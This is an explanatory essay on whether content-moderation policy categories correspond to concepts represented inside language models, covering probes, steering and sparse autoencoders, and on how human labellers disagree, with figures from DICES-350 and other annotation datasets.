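# Content-Policy Categories and the Concepts Language Models Represent

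## What a policy category is and what a model represents

Content policies are the written rules by which platforms and AI companies sort material into classes such as hate speech, self-harm or fraud. A policy category is one such class, defined by a rule and tied to a consequence, such as removing a post or refusing a request. A taxonomy is the full list of categories that an organisation, dataset or classifier uses. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes how platforms are turning to large language models to do the sorting. Developers also train models to refuse requests in some of the categories. A model contains no written rules and instead computes long lists of numbers from text. Researchers have found patterns in those numbers that track things like toxicity. It is much less clear whether the patterns have the same boundaries as the policy categories, which is best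 tested on borderline items.

### One video in three systems

In 2025 a Facebook user in India posted a video in Hindi about Udaiya Chamar, a nineteenth-century revolutionary. The video repeats the word "chamar", which is the man's name and also a word long used as a caste slur against Dalits. Dalit communities have reclaimed it over the past decade. Meta removed the video as hateful conduct. The user appealed, and Meta restored the video once the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, took up the case. The Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes this case and four similar ones.

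Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy prohibits content that "describes or negatively targets people with slurs". It makes exceptions for people who repeat a slur to condemn it or report on it, and for people who use one to refer to themselves or in an empowering way, provided the intention is clear. If the intention is unclear, Meta may remove the post. A moderator therefore has to identify the word and decide what the speaker is doing with it. Part of that decision involves what philosophers call the use-mention distinction, the difference between calling someone a name and quoting the insult. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) applies the distinction to classifiers that flag people for quoting the abuse they are criticising. The video is hard to classify even with this distinction, because its narrator is mostly just naming the hero. Meta explained the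 reversal in *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), which lists "highlighting historical realities and fostering understanding" among the permitted uses, although those words do not appear in the published rule's exceptions.

Suppose several labellers, meaning people or models that assign items to policy categories, label the video. A study by Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, suggests that they might disagree. Six to nine members of the communities concerned labelled each of three sets of 100 posts, one set for each of three English slurs. One question asked about context, and its eight options included "quote" and "discussion of slur", which roughly cover a history lesson. Agreement was low on every question, with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, no higher than 0.33. Dataset builders often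 keep only the answer that most labellers chose, the majority label. This hides the borderline cases, which are items where a sizeable share of labellers gave each answer.

A language model gets the caption and transcript as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers for each. The numbers at "chamar" reflect the preceding words as well as the word itself, so they will differ between a sentence about British rule and a sentence of abuse. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) shows how one might look for the difference. Its experiments used words with both a slang and a literal sense and recorded a model's internal activity only at those words. One could do the same with a slur in a lesson and in an insult. One would find some internal difference between the two passages, but it might not amount to "violates the policy."

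### Someone decides a category; a model learns a concept

A policy category includes a consequence for the content it describes, and that consequence can change while the description stays the same. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* page for advertisements is stricter than the ordinary rule of almost the same name. It bans slurs "in any context", including contexts that the ordinary rule permits, so the history video could be allowed as a post but rejected as an ad. Meta can also restrict content without removing it. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* includes the case of an educational video about anatomy that Meta first removed and then restored behind a warning screen.

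The description is also a matter of decision. The Oversight Board reports that in a Kenyan case, an automated system removed a comment because it contained a political insult on Meta's list of slurs, and the commenter's account received a strike. Meta took the word off the list in June 2025, which moved the boundary without requiring any change in how Kenyans used the word.

Other organisations define hate speech differently. Chance and Chang compare the hate rules of several guard models, which are classifiers that check prompts or responses against a policy. The rule for Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, covers text that "demeans or dehumanizes people", and on a plain reading the video, a tribute to a Dalit hero, does neither. The rule for Google's ShieldGemma explicitly lists racial slurs but allows positive references to a protected group, so a reader could argue either that the video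 violates it or that it doesn't.

It helps to distinguish what a text contains from how someone judges it. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) make this distinction by first recording which topics a text mentions, such as weapons or drugs, and then modelling how each labeller gets from those topics to a verdict of safe or unsafe. They give the example of an unclear rule that bans "offensive language" but leaves open whether quoting it for education counts.

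A model acquires its concepts differently. In pretraining it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and regularities that help with prediction tend to end up in its internal numbers. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that concepts related to trustworthiness become easy to separate early in pretraining, well before a developer trains the model to follow rules. The mix of text also matters. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one small model on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum. With 4chan at 25% of the data, toxicity was easier to read from the model's internals. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but toxicity became very easy to read from more of the model's components. Later training, in which developers reward some answers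 and penalise others, reshapes what the model has learned. A written policy can influence that stage only through the examples and rewards it leads people to choose.

### Reading the numbers

A hidden state is the list of numbers a model holds for a token. Each hidden state in the small model in *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) has 896 numbers, but our example has only two, with $(4, 3)$ as the hidden state at a slur. Models compute in stages called layers, each of which revises the hidden states from the layer below. The same token might have the hidden state $(2, 0)$ after an early layer and $(4, 3)$ after a later one, so a finding about hidden states has to specify the layer.

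Suppose two hateful posts have hidden states $(4, 3)$ and $(6, 5)$, and two harmless ones have $(1, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. The averages are $(5, 4)$ and $(2, 0)$. Subtracting one from the other gives the difference of means:

$$v = \mu_{\text{hateful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} = (5, 4) - (2, 0) = (3, 4)$$

This $v$ is a direction, a line through the space of hidden states along which some property appears to vary. Only its orientation matters for most purposes, so researchers often scale it to length 1. Here $v$ has length 5, so the scaled version is $(0.6, 0.8)$.

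Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$, it is $24/25 = 0.96$, so they point in almost the same direction. For $(3, 4)$ and $(4, -3)$, which are at right angles, it is 0. For vectors that point in exactly opposite directions, it is $-1$.

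A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict a label. The usual kind is linear and computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the hidden state, training determines the values of $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. With $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = -3$, the hateful post at $(4, 3)$ scores $\sigma(1.8)$, or about 0.86, and the harmless one at $(1, 1)$ scores about 0.17. The weights $w$ also define a direction, which may differ from that of the difference of means.

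Unlike a probe, which only reads the hidden state, steering changes it by adding a multiple of a direction while the model is running, to see how the output changes. Adding 5 times $(0.6, 0.8)$ to the harmless $(1, 1)$ gives $(4, 5)$, which the probe classifies as hateful by a wide margin. The opposite operation, ablation, subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along the direction. It changes $(4, 3)$ to $(1.12, -0.84)$, which is at right angles to $(0.6, 0.8)$.

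All of these need someone to choose the category in advance, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few parts from a large stock. Each part is a sparse feature with its own direction. Given a stock of $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, it could write $(4, 4)$ as 1 of the $(1, 0)$ part plus 5 of the $(0.6, 0.8)$ part, leaving $(0, 1)$ at zero. In *GPT and Prejudice* the stock has between 2,688 and 4,480 features depending on the layer, with only 50 active at once. People then inspect the text that activates a feature and give it a name, which is a guess at what the feature represents. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers recommends the neutral word "feature" over "concept" because an interpretable unit might encode something other than a concept, such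 as the model's own uncertainty.

### Concepts as directions: a hypothesis

Most of this toolkit relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as directions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a compact version in which each concept $C_i$ present in the text has its own vector $c_i$, and the hidden state is the sum of these vectors, $h = c_1 + \dots + c_n$. If policy categories such as "hate" and "fraud" were represented this way, finding one inside a model would mean finding its vector.

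*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version is false, because models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version has plenty of support but is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that the feature that failed was not one of the linear ones. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family". Lee and colleagues propose that each claim be about a particular model, layer, feature and dataset.

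Researchers trained a model on move sequences from the board game Othello and probed it for the colour of the piece on each square. Probes for black versus white were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for "mine" versus "yours" reached 99%. The model represented the board position, but it classified pieces by whose they were rather than by colour. People also choose the categories in a content policy, and a model may represent a related concept, such as insult or taboo word, that only partly overlaps with the policy category.

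### Four tests of correspondence

"The model represents hate speech" could mean several things, which four tests can distinguish. They check whether the category can be read from hidden states, whether it is distinct there from other categories and from harm in general, whether the model uses it, and whether its boundary matches the policy's on borderline cases.

Readability is the easiest to establish. Researchers train a probe on labelled examples and test it on new ones. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) did this in *Death by a Thousand Directions* for 55 kinds of harm, from racial hate to employment scams, using a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. Average accuracy was 0.90 on held-out items but fell to 0.65 on prompts from other datasets, a sign that a probe can pick up the wording of its training examples.

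A probe can detect a category without that category being distinct from others. When Shah and colleagues compared their 55 probe directions, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their combined squared length in all but one layer, so the probes for data theft and racial hate, for example, in effect pointed the same way. Each probe only had to separate its own category from harmless prompts, and it could do that using anything harmful prompts have in common. A harder test is whether the category residual still separates the category from other harmful ones. The residual is what remains of a category's direction after subtracting the part that lies along the general harm direction, which is the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts pooled over all categories. If the general harm direction is $(1, 0)$ and the category's is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the residual is $(0, 0.8)$.

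A low cosine similarity is not conclusive either, because in spaces with hundreds of dimensions even random directions are nearly at right angles, as Lee and colleagues point out. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), a direction that comes from a limited set of contrasting examples may also partly reflect whatever else co-occurred in them. If most of the hateful examples mention religion, the "hate" direction will partly represent religion.

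Information can sit in a hidden state without affecting the output, so a probe that detects it does not show that the model uses it. Testing for use requires an intervention. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) describes one for toxicity. The difference of means was easy to compute, but ablating it only stopped the model from refusing outright. The model still would not produce toxic text, so the experimenters concluded that they had no valid direction for toxicity. Interventions can also be hard to interpret. When Shah and colleagues ablated all 55 of their directions, the share of safe answers to harmful prompts barely moved, from 0.89 to 0.91. This does not show that the model had no use for the information, because new probes still did well after the ablation of each original direction. The information was therefore also available elsewhere, and the model could have drawn on it there. Steering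 along the main shared direction cut the success rate of one automated attack from 0.94 to 0.5, but steering can change the output even if the model does not normally rely on that direction.

A probe can have high average accuracy without having learned where a policy's boundary lies. If 950 of 1,000 posts are clear and 50 are borderline, a probe that gets every clear post right and guesses at random on the rest is 97.5% accurate. Published results show a similar problem. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026), the best probe scored 0.972 on a measure where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. On a second, harder dataset, the self-harm posts that probes missed were mostly figurative or involved legal matters, news or pop culture. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tested simple word-based classifiers, with no language model behind them, on pairs of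 Hindi-English posts in which one post uses a slur and the other condemns it. One classifier was right on 93% of single posts but consistent on only 82% of pairs.

A model computes the same hidden states whenever it is given the same input, and a better probe would not change this. The history video had the same words when Meta removed it and when Meta restored it, and it would have the same words if it ran as an advertisement. Similarly, Chance and colleagues found that labellers' answers on whether to report a post depended on whether they were asked to suppose that its author belonged to the group. If a decision depends on who is speaking or which rulebook applies, that information has to be in the model's input before any hidden state can reflect it. A test of the boundary also has to specify whose boundary it means, because the wording of the rule, the majority label and the decision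 after an appeal can put "Udaiya Chamar" on different sides.

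## How much human labellers disagree

Anyone who tests whether a model follows a policy's boundary needs human answers to compare with the model's. People give different answers, especially on borderline cases, and their disagreement limits how closely any model could match them. Measuring this disagreement takes some care, because two people can agree on most items while having quite different ideas of the category.

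### Correcting agreement for chance

Suppose two labellers review the same 100 posts. Each flags 20, including 10 that they both flag. They disagree on the 20 posts that only one of them flagged and agree on the other 80. That 80% agreement looks high largely because it includes 70 posts that neither flagged. Two people who rarely flag anything will agree on most posts even if they flag at random.

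Krippendorff's alpha allows for this. It compares the observed disagreement, $D_o$, with the disagreement that chance would produce, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is 20/100, or 0.20. To find $D_e$, put all 200 labels in a bag, 40 flags and 160 non-flags, and draw two without putting the first one back. The chance that they differ is:

$$D_e = 2 \times \frac{40}{200} \times \frac{160}{199} \approx 0.322$$

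So alpha is $1 - 0.20/0.322$, or about 0.38. The labellers disagree about 62% as often as they would by chance. If each had flagged 50 posts and they had still agreed on 80, $D_e$ would be about 0.503 and alpha would be 0.60. Alpha would be higher because the same raw agreement is harder to reach by chance when both answers are common.

Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference in practice. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 34 crowd workers labelled 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election. Pairs of workers agreed 92% of the time on whether a post was satire, yet alpha was 0.11. Satire was rare, and two people who each flag a random 5% of posts will agree on about 90.5% of them, so 92% is barely better than chance.

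Chance and colleagues, in their study of reclaimed slurs, treat an alpha of 0.80 as high. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, cite objections to how alpha defines chance and to how agreement measures behave when one answer is rare. Alpha also depends only on how many people gave each answer to each item. If 40% of labellers flag each item in a set of borderline cases, alpha is the same whether they are always the same people or different people each time. Telling these two situations apart requires knowing who gave which answer.

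### DICES and three other datasets

Dataset builders usually get three to five labels per item, which is too few to distinguish an item that splits people 60 to 40 from one that splits them 80 to 20. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected far more. The smaller of its two sets, DICES-350, has 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. All 123 labellers, who lived in the United States, judged the last reply in every conversation. They answered 16 questions covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a labeller who answered "yes" to any question was counted as judging the reply unsafe.

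Aroyo and colleagues then dropped 19 labellers for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 gave 36,400 overall verdicts. Just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, calculated alpha for DICES-350 and several other datasets:

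| What people rated | Dataset | Items | Labellers per item | Scale | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot replies | DICES-350 | 350 | 123 | 1–3 | 0.24 |
| Toxicity of social media comments | Kumar and colleagues, 2021 | 107,620 | 4.7 | 1–5 | 0.27 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | POPQUORN, 2023 | 1,500 | 8.7 | 1–5 | 0.29 |
| Politeness of emails | POPQUORN, 2023 | 3,718 | 6.7 | 1–5 | 0.44 |

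None of these figures is close to 0.80. The small differences among the first three mean little, because the items, scales and labellers all differ. Xu and colleagues calculated the safety figure from all 123 labellers, including the 19 whose work Aroyo's team had rejected, so some of that disagreement is probably due to carelessness.

DICES-350 also has labels from trust and safety experts, the people who write the guidelines for labellers. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. On 30% of conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", while the reverse happened on only 4%. A classifier that always matched the crowd's majority label would therefore agree with the experts on only 66% of conversations.

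### Members of the targeted group

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people judge posts about their own group differently from people outside it. The study used 6,822 machine-written posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Six people rated how toxic each post would be to the group concerned, on a scale from 1 to 5. Three of them belonged to the group (the ingroup) and three did not (the outgroup). The ingroup and outgroup disagreed on 27.5% of posts.

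Part of that gap is due to chance, since each side had only three people per post. If 30% of people would flag a post, two random panels of three from the same population would reach different majorities about a third of the time.

The direction of the disagreements is better evidence that a labeller's group membership matters. Outgroup labellers were more likely than ingroup labellers to see toxicity in posts about women, Black people, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. For posts about Asian people, ingroup labellers were more likely to see it. For the Latino, Mexican and Muslim groups, disagreements went in each direction about equally often. So outsiders don't simply overlook harm, and a correction that suited one group would make the labels worse for another.

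Suvarna and colleagues also showed labellers some of the posts inside a machine-written conversation. This reduced disagreement between the two sides for posts about Asian and Black people and increased it for the other six groups.

Using only ingroup labellers does not produce agreement either, as the reclaimed-slur study shows. Chance and colleagues recruited all their labellers through networks for AI researchers, so the labellers probably had similar educations too. Overall alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. When asked what kind of reclamation a post showed, the labellers all gave the same answer on only 3–7% of posts, and that answer was almost always "neither". Two labellers gave opposite labels to a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense.

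These figures come from only 21 people, and some are hard to interpret. Alpha was −0.06 on whether to report a post containing the n-word if its author were not Black. That value could result from either widespread disagreement or near-unanimity, because when almost everyone answers "yes", a few scattered "no" answers are enough to lower alpha to zero.

### Groups or individuals

Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) argue in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* that much of the disagreement is systematic. People from different groups read the same text in predictably different ways because they have had different experiences. On this view, a majority vote discards the smaller group's reading, which may be the most trustworthy one if the text attacks that group.

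*Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence for group differences. It uses the same data as the toxicity row in the table, in which 16,221 Americans also said whether comments should be removed, and compares people who judged the same comment. Women favoured removal 33% of the time and men 30%. Asian labellers favoured it 39% of the time, Black labellers 35% and Hispanic labellers 33%, all more often than White labellers.

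Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators to see how such differences could affect moderation. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the share of toxicity, as rated by women, that moderation removed fell from 22.5% to 12%. Teams that mirrored the US population still protected Black and LGB users the least. The simulation leaves out the rules and training that a real platform would use, so its results are not estimates for any actual platform.

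Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos studied disagreement by measuring polarisation, which they detect by looking for a second peak in the ratings. Suppose ten people rate a comment from 1 to 5, and five choose 1, one chooses 2, one chooses 4 and three choose 5. Moving from the main peak at 1 towards 5, the largest rise between neighbouring ratings is from one person at 4 to three at 5. Dividing that rise of two by the five people at the main peak gives a score of 0.4. A score of 0 means there is a single peak, and 1 means there are two equal, separate peaks.

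Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos then checked whether grouping labellers by a trait explained the polarisation better than random groups of the same size. Race and gender did so most consistently across four datasets, although most of the significant effects in the two DICES sets were below 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the other two datasets, some comments stayed polarised under every possible grouping. They suspect this is because those comments had only five or six labellers each. That seems right, since their measure counts even three people who answer 1, 1 and 3 as polarised.

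In the election study, demographic effects were detectable but mostly small. Wang and colleagues measured them with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two variables are unrelated and 1 when one fully determines the other. The strongest link, between political ideology and labelling a post as speculation, was 0.27. Labellers further to the right were somewhat more likely to label a post as hate speech. But only three of the 34 workers were Republicans, and one was "very conservative". Each worker labelled about 88 posts, so one conservative who labelled strictly could create an apparent pattern among conservatives.

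The way to avoid this problem is to give each labeller their own baseline of strictness and test whether demographic traits still predict the ratings. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) did this for four datasets of harmful language. In two of them, including POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, no trait had a reliable effect on its own. In a third, the only trait that predicted ratings in both halves of a randomly split pool of labellers was how much a person valued protecting others from harm. In the fourth, the toxicity data that Chen and Lee used, the consistent predictors were a labeller's attitudes to the particular comment, such as whether it should be removed. Those attitudes don't explain much about why labellers disagree, because whether a comment should be removed is nearly the same question as whether it is toxic.

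Labellers' traits did matter in combination with each other or with the text. Hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's, and women gave higher ratings to posts with slurs about prostitution. But when Maurer and colleagues compared the two halves of the split pool, which had similar demographics, only about half of such effects appeared in both.

I think these results and Chen and Lee's can both be true, although they seem to conflict and partly rest on the same data. *Who and What?* used a method that pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it could easily miss a gap of three percentage points. A gap that small also helps very little in predicting any one person's judgments. If half of the labellers are women, the difference between 33% and 30% accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in removal judgments.

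Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, where they tried to predict individual labellers' toxicity judgments. Adding demographics to their models did not significantly improve the predictions. The fallacy is to assume that what is true of women on average, for example, is true of a particular woman. Xu and colleagues had more success with a model that sends each labeller's demographics to specialised subnetworks. It outperformed the other models on toxicity for every group, but did worse on DICES-350, where demographics predicted little. The model also learns a separate profile of each labeller, so its successes may not be due to demographics alone.

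Disagreement between labellers need not be random. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that labellers have stable preferences of their own. Two labellers of the same age, gender and race may disagree because one consistently flags every insult and the other flags only threats.

### Asking for an opinion or imposing a rule

Disagreement also depends on what the instructions ask for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of guidelines. Descriptive guidelines ask for the labeller's own view, so the labels work like a survey and disagreement is part of the result. Prescriptive guidelines tell everyone to apply one reading, whatever they believe, so disagreement means that somebody made a mistake or that the guidelines are unclear.

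They tested the difference by giving the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. One group answered whether they personally felt that each post was hateful. Another had to decide whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The control group had the same question as the second group but only a short definition to go with it. Agreement is in Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure similar to alpha:

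| Instructions | Average agreement between pairs | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Labellers given a short definition disagreed as much as the control group, which had no rule, and they disagreed over the same posts. Only the detailed guidelines reduced disagreement.

A policy category is prescriptive, since a platform wants its moderators to apply its rule and not their own. Low agreement in an opinion survey therefore doesn't show that a policy is unworkable. A kappa of 0.78 shows that people can apply the policy's view of hate speech, though they may not share it. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that no guidelines cover every case, and labellers have to use their own judgment on the rest.

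They also warn against datasets whose builders wanted a single standard but left labellers to decide what it was. Such labels are a poor record of labellers' opinions and a poor statement of a rule, and a model trained on them learns a boundary that nobody chose.

### What a majority label discards

*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets. The builders of 48 settled disagreements between labellers by simple majority. The builders of another nine threw out the items that labellers disagreed about, which removes the borderline cases. For 78 datasets, the builders reported nothing about the labellers' demographics, so nobody can check whose views were outvoted.

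Majority votes hide which posts are borderline, and with few labellers they are also unreliable on those posts. If 40% of people would flag a post, a random panel of three will flag it by majority about 35% of the time, and two such panels will disagree about 46% of the time. With 104 labellers, as in DICES-350, the majority would flag it less than 2% of the time, so the label would be stable even though 40% of people disagree with it.

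Disagreement also puts a ceiling on how often any classifier can match people. Suppose a classifier gives one fixed answer per item, and we check each answer against a labeller picked at random. If a share $p_i$ of people would flag item $i$, the best it can do is to give the more popular answer every time. Over $N$ items its agreement is then:

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(p_i,\; 1 - p_i)$$

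Imagine a dataset in which 5% of people would flag each of the clearer items, which make up 70% of the total, and 40% would flag each of the rest. "Don't flag" is the more popular answer throughout. It matches 95% of people on the clearer items and 60% on the others:

$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.60 = 0.845$$

In this imaginary dataset, no fixed set of answers can agree with a random labeller more than 84.5% of the time. A classifier that never flags anything reaches this ceiling, so a score of 84.5% is not evidence that a classifier has learned anything about the category. That score is also higher than the human labellers would get, since two random labellers would agree only about 79% of the time. Alpha would be about 0.20, a little below the figure for DICES-350.

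Testing against majority labels raises the ceiling, even though labellers disagree just as much. In the same example, the ceiling is about 89% with panels of three and over 99% with panels of 104. A classifier can therefore score 99% against majority labels while disagreeing with two in five labellers on nearly a third of the items.

The ceiling also assumes that the classifier doesn't know whose answer it has to match. If the same 40% of people flagged all of the disputed items, a classifier that knew who they were could get every one of those items right and reach 96.5% overall. If different people flagged them with no pattern, knowing whose answer it had to match would not help. How much a classifier could gain from knowing this therefore depends on how much of the disagreement is stable, whether between groups or between individuals.

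Röttger and colleagues' experiment lets us estimate the ceiling on how often a classifier can match individual labellers. If two random labellers agree a share $a$ of the time, the ceiling is between $a$ and $(1 + \sqrt{2a - 1})/2$. That is between 73.9% and 84.6% for the people who gave their own opinion, and between 93.7% and 96.8% for those with detailed guidelines. A classifier that matched individual labellers 84% of the time would be close to the best possible in the first group, but in the second it would make mistakes that most people with the guidelines would not.

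## Why labellers disagree: misread tasks, unclear rules and different values

Two labellers may give a chatbot's reply opposite labels because one misread the task and judged the user's message instead, because they interpreted an unclear rule differently, or because they hold different values about what counts as harm. Oesterling and colleagues call these causes operational failure, policy ambiguity and value pluralism. A majority vote treats all three alike, but the researchers want to tell them apart because the remedies differ. Better training can fix a misread task and rewriting can fix an unclear rule, but a difference in values needs a decision about whose values to follow.

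Oesterling and colleagues try to find out why labellers disagree by inferring each labeller's working rule from the labels alone. They do this because asking labellers for their reasons takes time and money, and the answers may be wrong. Psychologists have found that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision, and the reasoning that language models write out can be just as unreliable.

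### Inferring a rule from labels

Their annotator policy model is a small model that predicts one labeller's verdicts from the concepts in each text. To get the concepts, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o go through BeaverTails, a dataset of user prompts and chatbot responses with safety labels, and list the words and phrases relevant to safety. They removed near-duplicates and merged related entries, such as "bullets" and "gunpowder" into "ammunition", which left 483 concepts. They then compared every text with every concept using a Google embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into nearby vectors. They counted the closest matches as present, about ten per text on average.

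The concepts are meant to describe only what is in a text, so "weaponry" is present whenever a reply mentions a gun, even if a labeller sees nothing wrong with the reply. Differences between two labellers' models should then reflect how each person weighs the same facts.

The labeller's model comes in two forms. One adds up weights:

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j w_j c_j\Big), \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

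Here $c_j$ is 1 if concept $j$ is present and 0 if not. Training sets the weights $w_j$ and the starting value $b$, and $\sigma$ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, as in a probe. When GPT-4o was the labeller, "weaponry" had a weight of 1.33 and "substances" had a weight of 1.19. If $b$ were −2, a text with only "weaponry" would score 0.34 and be classed as safe, and a text with both would score 0.63 and be classed as unsafe.

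The other form is a list of conditions, any one of which makes a text unsafe. Each condition is either a single concept or several concepts that must occur together. For GPT-4o, the list included "weaponry" alone and "substances" combined with "drug consumption methods".

In both forms, a text is safe by default and concepts can only count against it. Oesterling and colleagues reason that people call a text unsafe because of something in it, whereas nobody calls a text safe because it mentions food. But if adding a concept can never make a text safer, no concept can work as an exception, and content policies contain many exceptions. Meta, for example, permits a slur when the speaker is clearly condemning it. Neither form can express that rule using the concepts "slur" and "condemnation". It would need a concept like "slur used as an attack", and someone would have to interpret the text before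 applying the labeller's model.

Some of the 483 concepts are verdicts that already involve interpretation, including "offensive content", "ethical violations", "poor judgment" and "toxicity". On a second safety dataset, WildGuardMix, "offensive content" had the largest weight in the published models of both GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. Learning that a labeller objects to offensive content reveals little about what that labeller finds offensive, because the embedding model determines which texts count as offensive.

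The embedding model's concepts may also differ from those of a model that developers later train on the labels. A labeller's verdicts might depend heavily on "evasion techniques", for example, while the trained model has no corresponding concept. Checking this would require examining the trained model's hidden states with probes or sparse features.

### How well the inferred rules fit

Oesterling and colleagues first tried the method on five language models acting as labellers. The models had to label each item "safe" or "unsafe", but the prompt defined neither term. Each pair of models gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of the BeaverTails items. One item they labelled differently was a question about how to make a floor slippery, which the chatbot had answered by suggesting water or floor wax.

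The table gives the share of new items on which each labeller's inferred model predicted the label correctly. The last row is for models trained on the labels that came with the datasets.

| Labeller | BeaverTails, weights | BeaverTails, OR of ANDs | WildGuardMix, weights | WildGuardMix, OR of ANDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82% | 83% | 74% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 81% | 74% | 77% |
| Qwen2-7B | 73% | 71% | 79% | 79% |
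| Qwen3-4B | 76% | 73% | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81% | 80% | 77% | 77% |
| Dataset's own labels | 90% | 91% | 76% | 77% |

The inferred models' accuracy is respectable for such simple models, but may be too low for comparing labellers. On BeaverTails, the models mispredicted the five labellers' judgements on 17–29% of items, while the labellers differed from each other on only 10–20%. A difference between two inferred models could therefore come from fitting errors. On WildGuardMix, the OR-of-ANDs models also missed 38–52% of the texts the labeller had called unsafe.

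A few of the inferred rules are hard to believe. On WildGuardMix, the lists for GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B both classify any text with the concept "vaccination" as unsafe. Only 0.5% of texts had that concept, and many of them probably contained medical misinformation. The method found a concept that correlated with the labeller's objection rather than the objection itself.

A second check used two artificial labellers with known rules. Oesterling and colleagues told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe when labelling as "Alice" and drugs as safe when labelling as "Bob". They then compared the models inferred for each labeller. The concepts found only in Alice's model all concerned drugs, and those found only in Bob's all concerned weapons, as expected. But Alice and Bob disagree about entire topics, while labellers who disagree about borderline cases usually agree about the topic and differ over something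 finer, such as whether a question about drug prices is a request for help.

In the third check, GPT-4o made small changes to texts that a labeller had flagged, aiming to change the inferred model's prediction to "safe", and the labeller then judged the edited texts. The labeller's judgement matched the inferred model's prediction on most of them, but some of the edits make this weak evidence. One edit turned instructions for shipping a bomb into instructions for shipping a gift, which almost any labeller would call safe, whatever rule it followed. Another left a petrol bomb recipe unchanged and added a note calling it fictional. GPT-4o, which was also the labeller in that case, changed its label from unsafe to safe, apparently making an exception for fiction. The inferred models cannot express that kind of rule.

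### What the human labellers did

Oesterling and colleagues then studied human labellers, using the 350 chatbot conversations in DICES-350. They drew up 54 new concepts, including descriptions of what the user or model was doing, such as "user: seeking validation or permission" and "model: changing the subject". They inferred a list of conditions for each of the 123 labellers and another from the trust and safety experts' labels. Any condition on a labeller's list but not on the experts' suggested something the labeller was stricter about than the experts.

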